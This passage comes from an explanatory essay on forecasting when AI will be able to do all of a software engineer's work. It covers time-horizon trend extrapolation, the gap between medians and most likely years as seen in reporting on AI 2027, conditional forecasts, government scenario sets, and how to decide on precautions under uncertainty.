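| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 44% | 63% | 70% |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 14% | 42% | 61% |
| Threshold is 167 hours | 65% | 68% | 76% |
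| Threshold is 20,000 hours | 2% | 31% | 59% |
| Trend can't end | 33% | 64% | 82% |
| Trend has a 20% yearly chance of ending | 25% | 42% | 53% |
| Milestone certainly lies on the measure | 39% | 68% | 77% |
| 60% chance that it doesn't | 19% | 36% | 55% |

The threshold matters most for 2028, where it moves the answer from 2% to 65%. It still matters most for 2030, though the weight for a milestone off the measure comes close. By 2035 the threshold makes much less difference, because both paces would have passed 20,000 hours years earlier, and the chance that the trend ends takes over. People who argue about doubling times are therefore arguing about something that affects none of the three dates most. (The changes aren't equally extreme, so small differences between rows mean little.)

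A forecaster could state the result like this:

> If nobody deliberately slows AI down, there is about a 29% chance that AI will be able to do all of a software engineer's work by the end of 2028, a 52% chance by the end of 2030 and a 66% chance by the end of 2035. These figures come from extending the trend in METR's 50% time horizon on software tasks, giving equal weight to the pace since 2019 and the faster recent pace. They include a 30% chance that the time horizon can't be used to date this milestone. The 2028 figure could be anywhere from 2% to 65%, depending mainly on how long a task AI would have to handle. If the horizon is 130 hours or less in December 2027, all the dates would move later.

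That is five sentences where most reports have one year, but it would fit in a newspaper.

### The most likely year and the median

The most likely single year in the worked forecast is 2028, which contains two of the six arrival dates. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is March 2030. It is later than the most likely year because the milestone can't arrive before today but could arrive decades late or never. Someone who heard only "2028" would probably not guess that the forecaster sees a 71% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of that year.

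*AI 2027* illustrates this difference. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They left the scenario as it was because 2027 was still his most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Others on the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That label would have been more informative than the title, because readers can see from it that events would probably move more slowly than in the story.

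Many readers thought the team expected the milestone by 2027. In January 2026, after the team published a new model, the Irish Examiner's headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented the new dates as a retreat, though the article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Some had also mistaken results based on Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view, because the project's website displayed those results by default.

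Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 makes the change look a year longer. The project accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Two forecasts are comparable only if they come from the same person and use the same milestone and statistic.

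According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast at about that time peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a median of 2030. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, so even the best-known advocate of early dates left a one in ten chance that the milestone would take more than about 25 years.

In the comments on Ord's essay, a reader called it "a bit disingenuous" to build a public scenario around the most likely year. One of the scenario's authors replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine if the writers are open about it. This seems right as a rule for choosing a scenario, but the writers have to explain their choice where people will see it. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note near the top of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was only the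 most likely year.

A detailed story should also be read differently from a forecast. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out the details produces specific hypotheses, which can be useful even if each is unlikely. A story with 20 independent details, each 90% likely, has a 12% chance of getting them all right. Readers should therefore use such a story to see how one event could lead to another, and get probabilities from other sources.

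### Conditions and adjustments

Lifland and colleagues say the AI Futures Project's November dates hold only "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The project adopted this kind of condition only in August, when its forecasters admitted that their documents had implied an allowance for government intervention. In practice, they had not thought about it much, and some had assumed there would be none. Anyone who averaged their earlier dates was therefore combining forecasts that allowed for intervention with forecasts that assumed none.

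The condition also lets the forecasters predict a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027 and, in the same update, urge companies to pause without contradicting themselves. If the companies paused and no such system appeared in 2027, the forecast would not be proved wrong. A forecaster could abuse the condition to excuse a failed forecast, so forecasters should define a slowdown in advance. A treaty that limits training runs would clearly count and a chip shortage clearly wouldn't, but a rule that delays each release by a month is harder to classify.

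To get an unconditional probability, readers have to account for the chance that the condition fails. If they assign a 25% chance to a slowdown that would push the milestone past 2030, the 52% in the worked forecast becomes 39%. Headlines tend to omit conditions. Cotra wrote that the naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", and a reporter who cut those three words would turn an argument about a feedback loop into a prediction for 2027.

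The AI Futures Project's forecasters also adjust their model's output for errors they can't identify. In April 2025 two versions of their model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out. In August 2026 Halstead similarly lowered the probabilities he got from the model for an Automated Coder, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

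Adjustments can move a forecast date earlier or later. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland expected the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's date, but expected AI that matches top experts at almost everything a year and a half earlier than the model's date. He chose the earlier date because the model left out AI's effect on chip design and the wider economy. If the project's November forecasts are right, the delay he added for the coder made that date less accurate.

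Such adjustments are reasonable because a model's output is reliable only if the model is correct, which nobody believes. A forecaster could still use them to arrive at a date they already liked. Publishing both numbers, as the project does, shows how much of the forecast is judgment and lets people score that judgment later. The AI Futures Project's past medians show why some allowance is needed. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025, and Kokotajlo's moved from around 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2025.

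### Scenarios instead of dates

Official bodies mostly avoid dates and describe several possible futures. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has variations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same four. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises them in order: abilities level off and AI stays unreliable; AI becomes a useful assistant that improves gradually; AI becomes an expert collaborator that does professional work with little supervision; and AI matches or surpasses people at the thinking involved in remote work.

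The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (July 2026) similarly offers five scenarios for testing policies and stresses that they "are not predictions". They range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

Separate scenarios are useful when the possible futures differ widely. In the running example, a seven-month doubling time leads to a horizon of about 5,000 hours at the end of 2030, and a 3.6-month doubling time leads to about 500,000. A forecaster who takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale gets 50,000 hours, which neither trend predicts. With separate scenarios, a minister can ask whether a policy would work in each.

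The disadvantage is that "plausible" covers a wide range of probabilities. A planner would treat a 5% chance of a stall very differently from a 40% chance, and readers can easily assume that four listed scenarios have a 25% chance each. The scenario labels also depend on the baseline. The safety report described task length as doubling roughly every seven months. The pace METR reported in November would count as acceleration relative to that rate, but as continuation relative to the previous two years.

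Adding rough probabilities to the scenarios would fix much of this. In the worked forecast, the trend has a 35% chance of ending before 2031 and about a 33% chance of continuing at each of the two paces. Governments may have good reasons not to endorse such numbers, since a ministry that gives very fast progress a 33% chance will have to explain what it is doing about it. But officials who use the scenarios to divide a budget are already assigning probabilities to them, even if they don't write them down.

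### Should forecasters publish dates at all?

Some people think dates this uncertain do more harm than good. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes METR's chart as a Rorschach test. Enthusiasts took it as proof that AI would soon be able to do most human work, and people worried about AI took it as evidence that disaster was approaching. Executives changed company strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, though the chart measures none of these things. Forecasts can also reach people in power quickly. The Irish Examiner reports that the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview within weeks of its publication, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast a "work of fiction".

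The damage may come when the named year passes. Ord remarks that academics may mean the year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of the scenario as a firm prediction. If the public dismisses everyone who warned about AI and the milestone then arrives in 2031, the early date will have made people less prepared.

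Others argue that silence leaves people unprepared from the start. Scientists usually keep quiet until their evidence is strong, but Ord thinks this custom is wrong when the stakes are high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. One commenter on his essay argued that a public expert should warn about a serious risk that could come much sooner than people expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. Most of what is known about forecasters' errors comes from people who made such predictions.

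Dates would also remain in public debate if careful forecasters withheld theirs. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Without careful forecasts, the public would hear mainly from people with products to sell or strong reasons to be dismissive.

The case for publishing seems stronger overall, but it depends on what forecasters publish. The harms described in the first view come mostly from publishing single years, and anyone who releases one can predict how the press will report it. A full distribution means little to most people, and one commenter told Ord that his friends would need an hour of explanation. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another commenter proposed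 giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do for applicants' test scores. For the worked forecast, those would be August 2028, March 2030 and some time after 2035, and the gap between the last two is more informative than either date.

### Preparing without a date

A precaution can be worth taking even if the event probably won't happen soon enough to require it. Ord gives the example of a mayor who is told that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts consider it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but that doesn't justify the mayor in assuming it will.

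If a precaution costs C and would prevent damage worth L, it pays for itself on average when

chance that it is needed > C/L

A precaution that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, and that helps only if the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, is worth taking if the chance of that is above 10%. In the sensitivity table, the chance for 2028 ranges from 2% to 65%. That range is useless for picking a date, but eight of the nine rows are above 10%. Only someone certain that the threshold is as high as 20,000 hours should decline the precaution. A forecaster can therefore help someone decide whether to pay for it without settling most of the disagreements about AI.

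Waiting for better evidence also carries risk, because much of the uncertainty may last until the milestone is almost here, when only quick and blunt measures would be left. The horizon readings that could show which of the two paces is right won't exist until late 2027, seven or eight months before the faster pace would reach 2,000 hours.

The same reasoning supports some slow projects. Ord considers a book that needs five years to have an effect. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he sees a one in five chance that it arrives before the book can help, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. With the worked forecast, a project that takes effect at the end of 2030 keeps only 48%, but it is still better than a quick project that would do less than 48% as much good. A commenter on Ord's essay agrees that the forecast should be wide, but thinks most people should concentrate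 on early arrival, because a near future is easier to plan for and probably more dangerous.

Some responses to an early date are still unjustified. A company that dismisses its software engineers in 2027 because it expects AI to replace them soon risks a large loss if the milestone doesn't come on time, for a small gain if it does. The worked forecast gives a 71% chance that the company would still need engineers at the end of 2028.
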